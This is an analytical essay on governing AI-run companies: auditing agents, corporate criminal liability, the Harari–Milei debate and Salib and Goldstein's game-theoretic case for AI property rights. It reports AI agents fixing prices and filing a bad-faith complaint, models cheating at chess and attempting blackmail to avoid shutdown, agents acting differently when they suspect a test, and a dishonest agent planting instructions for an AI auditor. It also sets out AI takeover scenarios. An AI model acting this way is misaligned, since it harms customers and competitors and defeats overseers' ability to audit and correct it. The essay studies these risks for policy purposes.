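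Suspecting a test can make an agent worse at its job as well as better behaved. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report, describes how Fable 5.2 recalled the paper about Vending-Bench, took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap, cautiously placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, and finished twelfth.

This matters for Delaware's sandbox, a test that every AIC must announce to its trading partners. An agent that behaves well during 24 months of supervision may behave differently without it. Inspectors of human businesses deal with this problem by arriving unannounced, and Delaware could examine ordinary transactions after the fact without telling the agent which ones. This method wouldn't show how an agent behaves when it thinks it is unobserved if the agent assumes it is always being watched, but that might not matter if the assumption makes it behave well all the time.

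Auditors have learned not to rely only on a manager's records. In 1938, millions of dollars of inventory reported by the American drug company McKesson & Robbins turned out not to exist, and its auditors had never looked in the warehouses. The profession then began requiring auditors to observe stock counts and ask customers directly what they owed. An auditor of Ana's company could similarly compare the agent's log with the bank's payment records and the suppliers' copies of the agent's emails. Asking the old distributor about its prices would have exposed Opus 5.5. Such checks also take far less reading, but the Delaware draft's rule that the agent document every action does not provide for them.

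Benedict (2025), in *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?*, would go further by requiring autonomous organizations that hold assets or trade to keep publicly auditable records and have a switch that lets regulators intervene. Public records would let Ana's competitors see her supplier prices. An independent auditor with full access would probably provide most of the benefit with less harm to her business.

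### An auditor with the same blind spots

Software is the obvious choice for reading a hundred million tokens. Anthropic tried something similar in Project Vend by giving its AI shopkeeper an AI boss, named Seymour Cash, to stop it from giving things away. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. On some nights the two agents had long exchanges about "eternal transcendence". Neither objected to the onion contract. Anthropic's explanation is that both agents ran on the same model and so shared many weaknesses. Insurers worry about the same problem when a thousand companies use one model.

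An AI auditor should therefore at least come from a different developer than the agent it audits. Sarbanes-Oxley's separation of auditing from consulting similarly suggests that whoever supplies the agent should not also supply its auditor. Models from different developers may still overlook the same things if they were trained on much the same text, and nobody has measured how often they do in a real audit. An AI auditor also has to read what the agent wrote, so a dishonest agent could in principle leave an instruction in its log telling the auditor to report that everything is in order.

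In Project Vend, the less ambitious changes worked best. Anthropic made the shopkeeper check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and gave a separate agent the job of making custom clothing. Human firms have long used similar controls, such as having one clerk approve an invoice and another pay it. If Ana's purchasing agent cannot release payments and her payment agent cannot choose suppliers, a fraud can succeed only if both agents fail. This is a weaker safeguard than having two clerks when both agents run on the same model, but it still helps against a mistake that only one of them has the information to make.

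Someone must also sign the accounts. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a chief executive who certifies false accounts cannot easily blame the bookkeeper. If the agent prepares Ana's accounts, she is the only person who could certify them, and her signature would give little assurance unless she or a human accountant had checked some of the figures against the bank's records.

### Nobody to object

A human manager who wants to cheat usually needs help from people who may refuse or tell others. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues found in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025) that machines were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions. Explicit prohibitions written for the particular task reduced the machines' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. An owner who wants to defraud customers therefore faces one fewer obstacle when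 software replaces the staff. Laws that protect whistleblowers from dismissal cannot restore that obstacle, because the employees they would protect are gone.

*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a Vending-Bench test of Opus 5 in which agents could report one another by writing to a management address. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to sell water for at least $2.15, then undercut them at $2.14. Opus told Sol that it would not report this because Sol had competed, not committed fraud. When Opus matched the price, Sol complained to management that Opus had broken their price-fixing agreement and demanded a penalty. Between real companies, the agreement itself would have been illegal. Management answered every message by saying that it might or might not act, and it never did.

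Agents will evidently use a reporting channel, but they may use it to harm competitors, so somebody has to investigate the reports. Developers could train agents to report serious crimes to the authorities. But agents that mistook a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap would also report many innocent owners, and an owner with something to hide would choose a model that didn't report crimes.

People outside the company are a better hope. The courier who left Ana's boxes in the hallway may be the only person who ever saw her company do anything. Harry Markopolos, who worked for a competing investment firm, repeatedly warned the SEC about Bernard Madoff's fraud years before it collapsed in 2008. Since 2010, informants have been able to claim 10% to 30% of what the SEC collects in large cases, whether or not they work for the company. That programme covers only securities law, but a legislature that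 allowed companies without employees could offer similar rewards to suppliers, customers and delivery drivers who report other kinds of fraud.

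## Punishing a company that has no human manager

Once an informant has reported a fraud, a prosecutor has to decide whom to charge. Suppose Ana's agent forged safety certificates for 50,000 chargers without her knowledge. She may have committed no crime, and nobody can put the agent in prison, so the obvious defendant is her company.

### How the law punishes companies

A court can fine a company, make it compensate its victims and confiscate what it earned from the crime. It can also put the company on probation and require it, for example, to set up a programme to prevent further offences. Some companies have to accept a monitor, an outsider who checks for a few years whether they have changed. Regulators can withdraw a licence or bar a company from government contracts, which may hurt a bank or an arms manufacturer more than any fine. Courts seldom dissolve companies for misconduct, but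 US sentencing guidelines tell judges to take all the assets of a company that operated mainly for criminal purposes.

A monitor might be more effective at an AI-run company than at most others, because she could set spending limits in the payment system and would not have to rely on staff who might protect one another. Dissolving the company would be less effective than usual, because Ana could start another with the same agent.

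### How companies became liable for crimes

Judges once doubted that a company could commit a crime that required intent, since it has no mind. The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *New York Central R. Co. v. United States* (1909). The railroad had published its rates for carrying sugar but secretly refunded 5 cents per hundred pounds on shipments to a Detroit dealer, Edgar & Son. The refund kept the sugar from going by water and helped Edgar & Son against its competitors. A 1903 federal law banned such rebates. The trial court fined the railroad $108,000 and its assistant traffic manager $6,000.

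The railroad's lawyers objected that fining a company for its managers' crimes takes money from every stockholder and so punishes the innocent. The Supreme Court upheld the fine. Companies already had to pay damages for wrongs their agents committed at work, even when the agents disobeyed express orders, and the Court thought criminal liability went only a step further. Economic Sociology & Political Economy's *Leveling mountains to define Corporate Liability* (2017) reproduces part of a treatise the Court quoted, according to which a corporation that can "level mountains, fill up valleys, lay down iron tracks" can also intend to do so.

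The Court also made the practical argument that the ban on rebates would fail if only individuals faced punishment, because the company would keep the profits. An AI-run company creates the opposite problem, since the state can punish the company but may find no individual to punish.

### Why prosecutors still charge people

The stockholders' complaint is still partly valid. A company may be fined years after the crime, when the manager responsible has left with a bonus and other people own the shares. Prosecutors therefore try to charge individuals too, and those who fear prison often give evidence against their superiors. In 2015 the US Justice Department announced that companies would get credit for cooperating only if they identified the people involved.

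The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations* reports that federal courts sentenced 110 organizations in fiscal year 2025, two-thirds of them with fewer than 50 employees. In 62% of the cases, prosecutors had separately indicted at least one related individual. The Commission classified 23% of these individuals as owners, 13% as board members and 10% as managers or supervisors. The other 54% held no high-level position and may include people from outside the organization. So even when humans run a company, more than a third of convictions come without separate charges against any related individual.

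In the same data, 8% of organizations had a history of misconduct, counting civil cases and pending charges. That figure probably understates the problem among large companies, because the commission does not count deferred prosecution agreements, under which prosecutors drop the charges if the company keeps to the terms for a few years. Large companies often avoid conviction this way. In 2021 Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said that 10% to 20% of the Justice Department's significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with it before. Neither figure is a reoffending rate, which would require following companies over time.

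The Boeing case shows how penalising a company and prosecuting individuals can both fall short. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had deceived regulators about its 737 Max aircraft. Three years later the Justice Department found that it had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper compliance programme. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former test pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

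### When a fine is not enough

Suppose an illegal scheme would earn a company $10 million, the authorities have a 20% chance of discovering the scheme, and the fine is $30 million. The fine is three times the gain, but on average the company pays only $6 million (20% of $30 million), so its average profit is $4 million. If the court also confiscates the $10 million when the scheme is discovered, the average profit is still $2 million.

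Without confiscation, the fine would have to exceed $50 million to make the scheme unprofitable. A company with $15 million cannot pay that, so raising the fine above $15 million makes no difference to it. The judgment-proof problem therefore weakens fines as well as damages.

Suppose the scheme needs a human manager to carry it out. If prosecutors convict her in half of the cases they discover, she has a 10% chance of going to prison. If she would want $5 million to take that risk, the company would lose money by paying her, because the scheme is worth only $4 million to it. An AI agent needs no such payment, so the scheme is profitable if an agent carries it out. Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre make the same argument about their "machine corporations", which can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine.

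The $5 million figure is invented, and a manager who is sure she will never be caught would ask for much less. Research on crime generally finds that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Better detection would also help against software, because with the same $30 million fine, the scheme loses money once the authorities discover more than a third of such cases.

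### Harari and Milei on punishment

Milei's *Financial Times* article of June 2026 called limited liability a "precondition" for the existence of non-human corporations, in a passage that The Irish Times quotes. Harari answered in the same newspaper on 8 June under the headline "We should not grant legal personhood to AI agents", according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari* (2026). The full argument appears in Harari (2026), in *Se l’intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende*, the authorized Italian translation. It has four premises:

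1. Human chief executives want their companies to succeed and fear bankruptcy, but they care even more about their own freedom and fear prison.
2. Prison means nothing to an AI, so an AI chief executive would have only the company's interests to consider.
3. AI models will break rules to reach a goal. In a Palisade Research study, models from OpenAI and DeepSeek often cheated at chess by tampering with the game when they were losing.
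4. Bankruptcy would be like death for an AI chief executive, so it would presumably do anything to avoid it.

Harari concludes that it is unclear what sanctions could control such an executive.

In his reply of 18 June, published by the Office of the President of Argentina, Milei answers the third premise by pointing out that humans look for loopholes too. He argues that nobody proposed abolishing companies after Enron, and that legislators can close loopholes. His main objection is that the second and fourth premises conflict. If bankruptcy is death, an AI has more to lose than a human executive ("death rather than prison"), so it should stay well within the law. Milei thinks AI firms will probably be more cautious than human ones. He adds that he would rather have assets to claim against than nothing.

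Both premises can be true, because fear of bankruptcy discourages crime only when crime makes bankruptcy more likely. Suppose a healthy company has a 1% chance of failing this year, and a fraud would add a 20% chance of a ruinous fine. An agent that cared only about the company's survival would refuse to commit the fraud, which fits Milei's argument. If the company instead had a 90% chance of failing, and the fraud would save it unless someone discovered it, the same agent would commit the fraud to reduce the chance of failure to 20%, which fits Harari's argument.

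Human managers of failing companies face the same temptation, and the directors of the City of Glasgow Bank gave in to it. But human managers can still be sent to prison after the company is gone, so the absence of that threat matters most when a company is in trouble.

Milei's prediction has another weakness. An agent that pursued only survival would ignore any fine the company could easily pay, and the median fine in the American cases was $500,000. If it pursued profit instead, it would calculate whether the $10 million scheme would make money after any likely fine.

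Milei also promises that autonomous firms would face the same penalties as companies whose human managers do wrong, but this leaves out the penalties those managers can face themselves. His point about assets concerns compensation, while Harari's argument was about deterrence. A fine meant to deter can also use up money needed for compensation, and American judges must reduce a fine that would prevent a company from compensating its victims.

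### Can a penalty reach the software?

Harari and Milei both treat the company's bankruptcy as the AI's death, which is doubtful. If Ana's company failed, the developer would go on selling the model, and Ana could install her agent in a new company with its memory intact. *How to Count AIs* cites an experiment in which models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down, but a model that acts to keep itself running may not act to keep a charger company solvent.

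In the same article, Arbel and colleagues expect agents to obey the law to keep the resources they need, so their argument does not rely on fear. But a fine that takes all of one company's money leaves copies of its agent in other companies free to continue, as with their example of twins who share every goal.

Copying can also help the authorities. Suppose ten companies run copies of one agent, each tries the $10 million scheme, and investigators have a separate 20% chance of discovering it at each company. They then have an 89% chance of discovering it at one or more of them. If that leads them to check every company that uses the agent, each company's average fine rises from $6 million to almost $27 million, far more than it stood to gain. Without a register that shows which companies use the same agent, investigators wouldn't know which others to check, and the average would stay at $6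 million.

A court could also act against the agent itself. The US Federal Trade Commission has already made companies delete software, including facial recognition algorithms that the photo app Everalbum had developed from its users' pictures. Such an order deprives the company of something valuable, whether or not the software has any interest in surviving. Deletion makes more sense as a way to stop a dangerous agent than as a threat to deter one. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that humanity's power to switch AI off would be the main reason for a superintelligent system to seize control, and proposes offering such systems legal personhood with basic rights. Giving up the off switch because of that prediction seems rash, but even a much weaker agent that wanted to keep running would have a reason to hide evidence from a court that might delete it.

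Retraining has an advantage over punishing people, because a developer can correct a fault in every copy it controls. However, Ana only rents the model, so the court would have to order the developer to retrain it. Somebody would also have to check that the agent had stopped forging certificates and had not merely learned to recognize inspections.

Cutting off an agent's computing power stops it regardless of its goals, but only if it can't get computing power from another supplier. Blycha and colleagues would add a "legal kill switch", which would revoke a registered agent's authority to act. Businesses that checked the register would then refuse the agent's orders, but others could still deal with it.

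### Proving what the company intended

American federal courts usually convict a company because an employee or other agent committed the crime at work, at least partly for the company's benefit. If software forged the certificates and no human knew, there may be no guilty mind to attribute to the company. Under the 1903 law on rebates, the acts of a railroad's officers and agents counted as the railroad's own. A legislature could extend such a rule to software, but it would still have to define intent for a machine.

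Evidence of a machine corporation's intent may be hard to read. Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre expect it to be in reasoning logs that could run to millions or billions of documents. Some developers are also training models to reason in formats that are harder for people to follow. Hoel and Aguirre would ban reasoning that people cannot read, and make developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability for harm. A ban would preserve useful evidence, although a readable explanation can still be false.

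Delaware's draft would presume intent, which may work in a civil lawsuit. In a criminal trial, the presumption could conflict with *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), in which the Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the judge had told jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their actions.

Britain offers a way to avoid much of the difficulty. Under a law in force since September 2025, a large organization commits a crime if an employee or someone else acting for it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud. A similar law for AI agents could make a company guilty if its agent deceived customers and the company had not taken reasonable precautions. The jury would then consider what limits and checks the company had set up, which is a more familiar task than deciding whether a neural network intended to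 deceive. The law would also reward precautions, which companies evidently neglect. In fiscal 2025, American judges assessed whether 36 organizations had effective compliance programmes, and only one did.

### A human to hold responsible

Hoel and Aguirre propose that every company have an identifiable human in control, which would give prosecutors someone to charge. Whether charging that person is fair depends on what they could have done to prevent the crime.

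American food and drug law already has a rule of this kind. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees because rats had got into a warehouse in Baltimore. He had delegated sanitation, but he had the authority to fix the problem and inspectors had warned him. His fine was $250. The Court accepted that an executive who was powerless to prevent a violation would have a defence. If the same rule applied to AI-run companies, Ana would be responsible for ignoring complaints about her certificates, but not for a forgery that no reasonable check would have revealed.

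Without such a defence, the named human could become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had not recognized her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been watching a phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez could have braked, so some blame was fair, but she was the only one criminally punished, even though federal investigators also criticized Uber for failing to guard against bored drivers.

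A person supervising an AI agent that makes thousands of decisions a day would be in a worse position than Vasquez, who had to watch only one road. Punishing people for decisions they had no realistic chance to stop would do little to prevent crimes. It might make careful people refuse the job unless they got real control, which would be useful, but owners could then pay a stand-in, as companies once paid residents of Sark. A law could discourage this by making the owner liable as well whenever the named supervisor could not switch off the agent or block its payments.

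If the person has those powers and uses them sensibly, an agent may still deceive them along with the customers. It would be wrong to send anyone to prison for that, so only the company is left to punish. If a scheme would gain the company $10 million and had a one in five chance of being discovered, the company would need to have more than $50 million to lose for punishment to deter it.

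## AI systems as owners, and the growth of corporate power

A fine on Ana's company takes money from Ana, but the agent that forged the certificates loses nothing. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue anyone who injures them. Humans would own the A-corp, which Salib and Goldstein also helped to devise, but nobody would own these systems. Ana would hire her agent instead of renting it from a developer. The agent would keep its pay and spend it on whatever goal it had, and it could leave for a competitor that paid more.

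Their case rests on human safety and does not depend on whether AI systems can suffer. It applies to systems of roughly human ability whose goals differ from what people want, because people can switch off much weaker systems, and no law would restrain one that could defeat humanity at no risk to itself.

### A game in which both sides attack

Under present law, a developer owns its AI system and may delete or retrain it. Salib and Goldstein expect developers to do so whenever a replacement would serve them better. For example, a system whose goals overlap 40% with its owner's is worth much less to the owner than one with an 80% overlap. The system would then have a reason to resist, because it cannot reach its goal if the developer deletes it or changes that goal. If it did resist, the government would probably help the developer, so the system would have to treat people in general as opponents.

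Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and AIs, in which each side can attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking means shutting the AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely. For AIs, it means permanently disempowering humanity, since a smaller attack would provoke a counterattack. A side that ignores the other pursues its own goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AIs |
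|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs 1,000; humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000; humans 0 |
| AIs ignore the humans | AIs 0; humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000; humans 3,000 |

The numbers are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter. If humans don't attack, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by not attacking. The AIs therefore do better by attacking whatever humans do, and the same reasoning applies to humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side ends up with 1,000 when it could have had 3,000 if neither attacked.

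Threatening to punish AIs that attack would add little when they already expect deletion. A legislature could instead forbid humans to delete them. Suppose this rule gave 1,500 to AIs that put up with human control and 3,500 to humans. The AIs would then prefer obedience to war. But the rule works only for some payoffs. If a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give the AIs more than 1,000 and still keep the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. Humans would also lose by keeping their promise, so the AIs would have reason to doubt it.

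### How trade changes the payoffs

Trade is different because both sides gain from it. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that invents a vaccine in return for computing power. Without courts, each side would do best by taking what the other supplied and giving nothing back. If a court penalizes cheating, an honest deal is worth 3 to each side and cheating is worth only 2. The two sides can trade repeatedly but attack only once. After 1,667 trades, each has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have seized by attacking.

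The contracts would cover only ordinary bargains, which courts could enforce, and the prospect of more would give each side a reason not to attack. They would not include a promise of peace, because nobody could enforce one. If the AIs broke it, there might be no courts left.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade has this effect among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Most research on wars between countries supports the same conclusion, although Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

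Even with trade, attacking remains the best reply to an attack, so each side should trade only if it is fairly confident that the other will too. The less trade is worth, the more confident it must be. With these payoffs, if trade is worth 10,000 to each side in the long run, a player should trade if it thinks the other is more than 17% likely to do so. If trade is worth only 5,001, the player must be 99.9% sure. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak, because giving up the chance to exploit them would be a sacrifice and so would show that humans were serious.

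### Would AIs keep needing people?

The calculation ignores the possibility that trade will end. If each trade has more than a one in 1,667 chance of being the last, the expected total never reaches 5,000. With one trade a day, that is about a 20% chance each year that trade ends. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting future gains would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but this holds only below that threshold. The model also fixes the payoff from attacking at 5,000, although an AI that grew rich through trade might find an attack easier, and there would be more to seize.

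Much therefore depends on whether AIs continue to need anything from people. Salib and Goldstein argue that they might, because of comparative advantage. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she saves money by paying an accountant $300, because she can earn $500 in that half hour. Similarly, an AI might pay people to maintain its servers even if its own robots could do the job better.

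An AI can copy itself, so it would not run short of time as the lawyer does. It might run short of energy, which people also need, or of specialized chips, which they do not. Salib and Goldstein accept that if energy were the limit, the AI would do better to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They suggest that a very capable AI might end the shortage by developing fusion power. But land could pose the same problem, since people need it to grow food and an AI could use it for data centres and solar panels. Comparative advantage also does not guarantee people a wage they can live on. Horses could still pull ploughs after farmers bought tractors, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

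Peace could also leave people with very little. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side would expect to get 40% of the original resources from a war, so it should accept any peaceful division that gives it more. If the AIs instead had a 90% chance of winning, they would expect 72% and humans would expect 8%, so both sides should accept a settlement that left humans with 10%.

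The argument also depends on courts that both sides trust. An AI would have to believe that human judges would enforce its contracts against humans for decades, and that no legislature would tax away its earnings. Salib and Goldstein reply that few governments do this to foreign companies, because they want the trade to continue. But Mexico took over its foreign oil companies in 1938, and other countries later did the same. People would also have to believe that a rich AI would obey a judgment against it, rather than move its money or buy the bank that held it.

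Finally, humans are not a single player. Developers would probably oppose the law, because each would lose valuable property if its system gained these rights, while everyone would share the benefit of peace. AIs might not be a single player either. Salib and Goldstein suggest that copies with the same goal might act together, but one AI with a different goal could attack while the rest were trading.

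The proposal seems most useful for a period in which AI systems are dangerous but still depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs. But an AI could use that period to gather the resources it would need to do without people. Salib and Goldstein reply that the conflict would come sooner if AI systems had no rights. This reply is convincing only if the prisoner's dilemma describes the situation correctly, and they acknowledge that other games might fit it. If people could keep an AI under control without trading with it, giving it property would make it more dangerous for no benefit.

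### Rights that people can withdraw

Salib and Goldstein would attach conditions to these rights. AIs could not improve their own abilities without human oversight, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AIs should vote, but point out that foreigners and foreign companies have secure contract rights without a vote.

Alexander and colleagues doubt that rights modelled on those of a company would satisfy either side. Such rights would belong to a legal entity associated with the AI, while the AI itself would remain property. The law could also dissolve that entity, so an AI that wanted security would prefer rights that nobody could remove.

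Alexander and colleagues tentatively favour "legal identity" for future AI systems that closely resemble people. Governments recognize this status when they register a birth. An AI would get an "existence certificate" instead of a birth certificate, and with it a right to continue existing and freedom from slavery. They think today's systems should remain property.

They worry mainly that the law will stop making sense when people want to marry robots, leave them money or set them free. This seems overstated, because many people already leave money for their pets' care through trusts without the pet becoming a legal person, and an official can refuse to register a marriage to a robot without contradicting any other rule.

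Legal identity would also make it harder to remove a dangerous system. A car maker can recall a faulty model, but Alexander and colleagues accept that a recall of AI systems with fundamental rights would have to respect those rights. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) proposes reconciling AI rights with safety through due process. A judge might review a shutdown much as judges review the detention of a prisoner. In an emergency, the shutdown would have to come before the review, but this may matter less for software than for people, since the operator can switch the software on again.

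*Against Coercion* would go further and give an AI inalienable ownership of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of the computing power it needs to exist. No creditor could seize these, so someone the AI had injured could collect only from its other assets.

People may need to be able to withdraw an AI's rights in order to stop it if it is dangerous, but rights that can be withdrawn may not reassure an AI enough to keep it peaceful. Salib and Goldstein expect people to unite and override AI rights after a failed AI takeover. They are probably right, but an AI that had done nothing wrong could then lose everything because of what another AI did, so it would have less reason to rely on its rights.

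Chesterman objects to treating AI systems like companies, partly because a manufacturer could tell accident victims to sue a self-driving car that owned nothing. Salib and Goldstein's AI systems would own assets, but developers could still tell victims to sue the AI system instead of them, so a legislature would have to keep developers liable too. Chesterman thinks most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but none has to and all should refrain for now. He also observes that the circle of legal persons "rarely shrinks", which makes it important whether a limited grant of rights would stay limited.

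### How American companies gained constitutional rights

Harari has warned that legal personhood would give AI a master key to the financial, economic and political systems. One could reply that a legislature can let AI-run companies trade but withhold all other rights. American companies started out with roughly that arrangement.

In the 1819 Dartmouth College case, Chief Justice John Marshall called a corporation "an artificial being" that had only the properties its charter gave it. But the Supreme Court also decided that the charter was a contract, which the state could not rewrite as it liked. States responded by including in later laws a clause that reserved their power to amend charters. Any law on AI-run companies should contain a similar clause.

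Corporations got their constitutional rights from judges. In *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), a tax dispute, Chief Justice Morrison Waite announced before the lawyers began their arguments that the judges all believed the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection applied to corporations. The states had ratified that amendment in 1868, mainly to protect formerly enslaved people. The Court then decided the case on whether officials had wrongly included the railroad's fences in its assessment, and never explained Waite's remark. The court reporter put the remark in the notes at the head of the published decision, and later judges treated it as settled law.

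Corporations gained other rights unevenly. In 1906 the Court gave them some protection against unreasonable searches but refused them the right not to incriminate themselves. In 1978 it let a bank spend money on a referendum campaign. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), it ruled five to four that the government could not stop corporations from spending their own money for or against candidates, as long as they acted independently of the candidates' campaigns. Corporations still may not give money directly to federal candidates.

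In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the owners of a chain of craft shops objected on religious grounds to certain contraceptives that their employees' health insurance had to cover. Alexander and colleagues cite the case as giving private companies the right to free exercise of religion, but the decision rested on a statute, the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, rather than on the Constitution. The Act protects any "person", and under a general federal law that word normally includes corporations. A legislature that makes an AI-run company a person could therefore unintentionally give it rights under older statutes.

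Companies have never gained a vote in state or national elections, so some limits on corporate power do last. But several Delaware towns let companies that own property vote in local elections. In a 2018 referendum in Newark, Delaware, a property manager who controlled several companies voted 31 times. Alexander and colleagues cite such multiple voting as a reason not to let companies vote. The problem would be worse if AI agents made companies almost free to create.

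Whether AI-run companies would receive constitutional protection depends on why judges protect companies. The *Hobby Lobby* majority reasoned that protecting the company protected the people who owned and controlled it. That reasoning covers Ana's company but not one without an owner. But in the 1978 case, the Court reasoned that the value of speech to the public does not depend on who is speaking. Judges could apply that reasoning to a company that consisted of software and a bank account.

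Harari's warning therefore applies more strongly in the United States than in countries whose courts have given companies fewer rights. Delaware could try to bar AICs from political spending, but *Citizens United* rejected the idea that a state can make companies give up political speech in exchange for the advantages of incorporation. Campaigners in Montana proposed in 2025 that the state stop granting companies the power to spend money on politics, though federal courts might see little difference between that and a ban. Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding AIs to invest in political influence, which could also fail under *Citizens United*.

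### The competition for charters

State limits on companies also weakened, because companies could choose which state to register in. In 1889 New Jersey let companies own shares in other companies, which most states did not allow. A single holding company could then control much of an industry, and Standard Oil reorganized as a New Jersey holding company in 1899. Fees from such companies soon paid for a large share of New Jersey's budget.

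Delaware copied New Jersey's corporation law in 1899 and charged less. In 1913 New Jersey's governor, Woodrow Wilson, persuaded its legislature to restrict holding companies, and businesses went to Delaware. New Jersey repealed most of the restrictions within a few years but never regained its position. Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis later described the competition as a race "not of diligence but of laxity".

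Scholars still disagree about whether this race harmed shareholders. If Delaware let managers cheat investors, investors should pay less for shares in Delaware companies, which would give founders a reason to register in a stricter state. But the tenant whose flat burned down was not a potential investor in Ana's company. The competition gives states no similar reason to protect strangers like the tenant, and may give them a reason not to.

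Competition between countries could undermine the conditions that Salib and Goldstein attach to AI rights, such as limits on copying and self-improvement. An AI that owned property could copy itself to a data centre abroad, perhaps within hours. A country that wanted its taxes could offer to drop the limits, and stricter countries would then have to choose between relaxing their own and losing the business.

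### Refusing foreign companies

A country that decided not to create AI-run companies might still have to deal with those formed elsewhere. Courts usually decide whether a company exists, and who may run it, by the law of the place where it was formed. Chesterman expects that if one country gave AI systems some kind of legal personality, others would probably recognize it.

Idaho could require a Delaware AIC to register before opening a shop in the state. It could hardly stop the AIC from mailing chargers to customers there, because the US Constitution limits how far states can obstruct interstate trade.

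The European Union's rules are stricter still. A Danish couple formed their company, Centros, in Britain to avoid Denmark's minimum capital requirement of 200,000 kroner, although they planned to do business only in Denmark. Danish officials refused to register a branch, and in 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled that they had to register it. If one EU country allowed AI-run companies, the others might have to accept them unless they could show a strong public interest in refusing.

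European countries have more freedom to turn away a company from Argentina, though treaties can limit that freedom. Under a 1954 treaty, for example, Germany and the United States recognize each other's companies, probably including a Delaware AIC.

Refusing to recognize any foreign AI-run company could hurt the people the refusal was meant to protect. If a Spanish court treated an Argentine AI-run company as nonexistent, a Spaniard injured by the company would have to find an owner to sue, and there might not be one. American states generally have a better rule for unregistered companies from elsewhere. Such a company cannot start a lawsuit in the state's courts, but its contracts remain valid and others can sue it. A country could apply this rule to foreign AI-run companies and register only those with enough capital, insurance and a named human in control.

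Some online companies would never need to register, so countries would have to act together to restrain them. Chesterman suggests an international charter to prevent any one country from granting or denying recognition in a way that unsettles the rest. Countries that hoped to earn fees from AI-run companies, as New Jersey and Delaware did from holding companies, would have the least reason to sign it.
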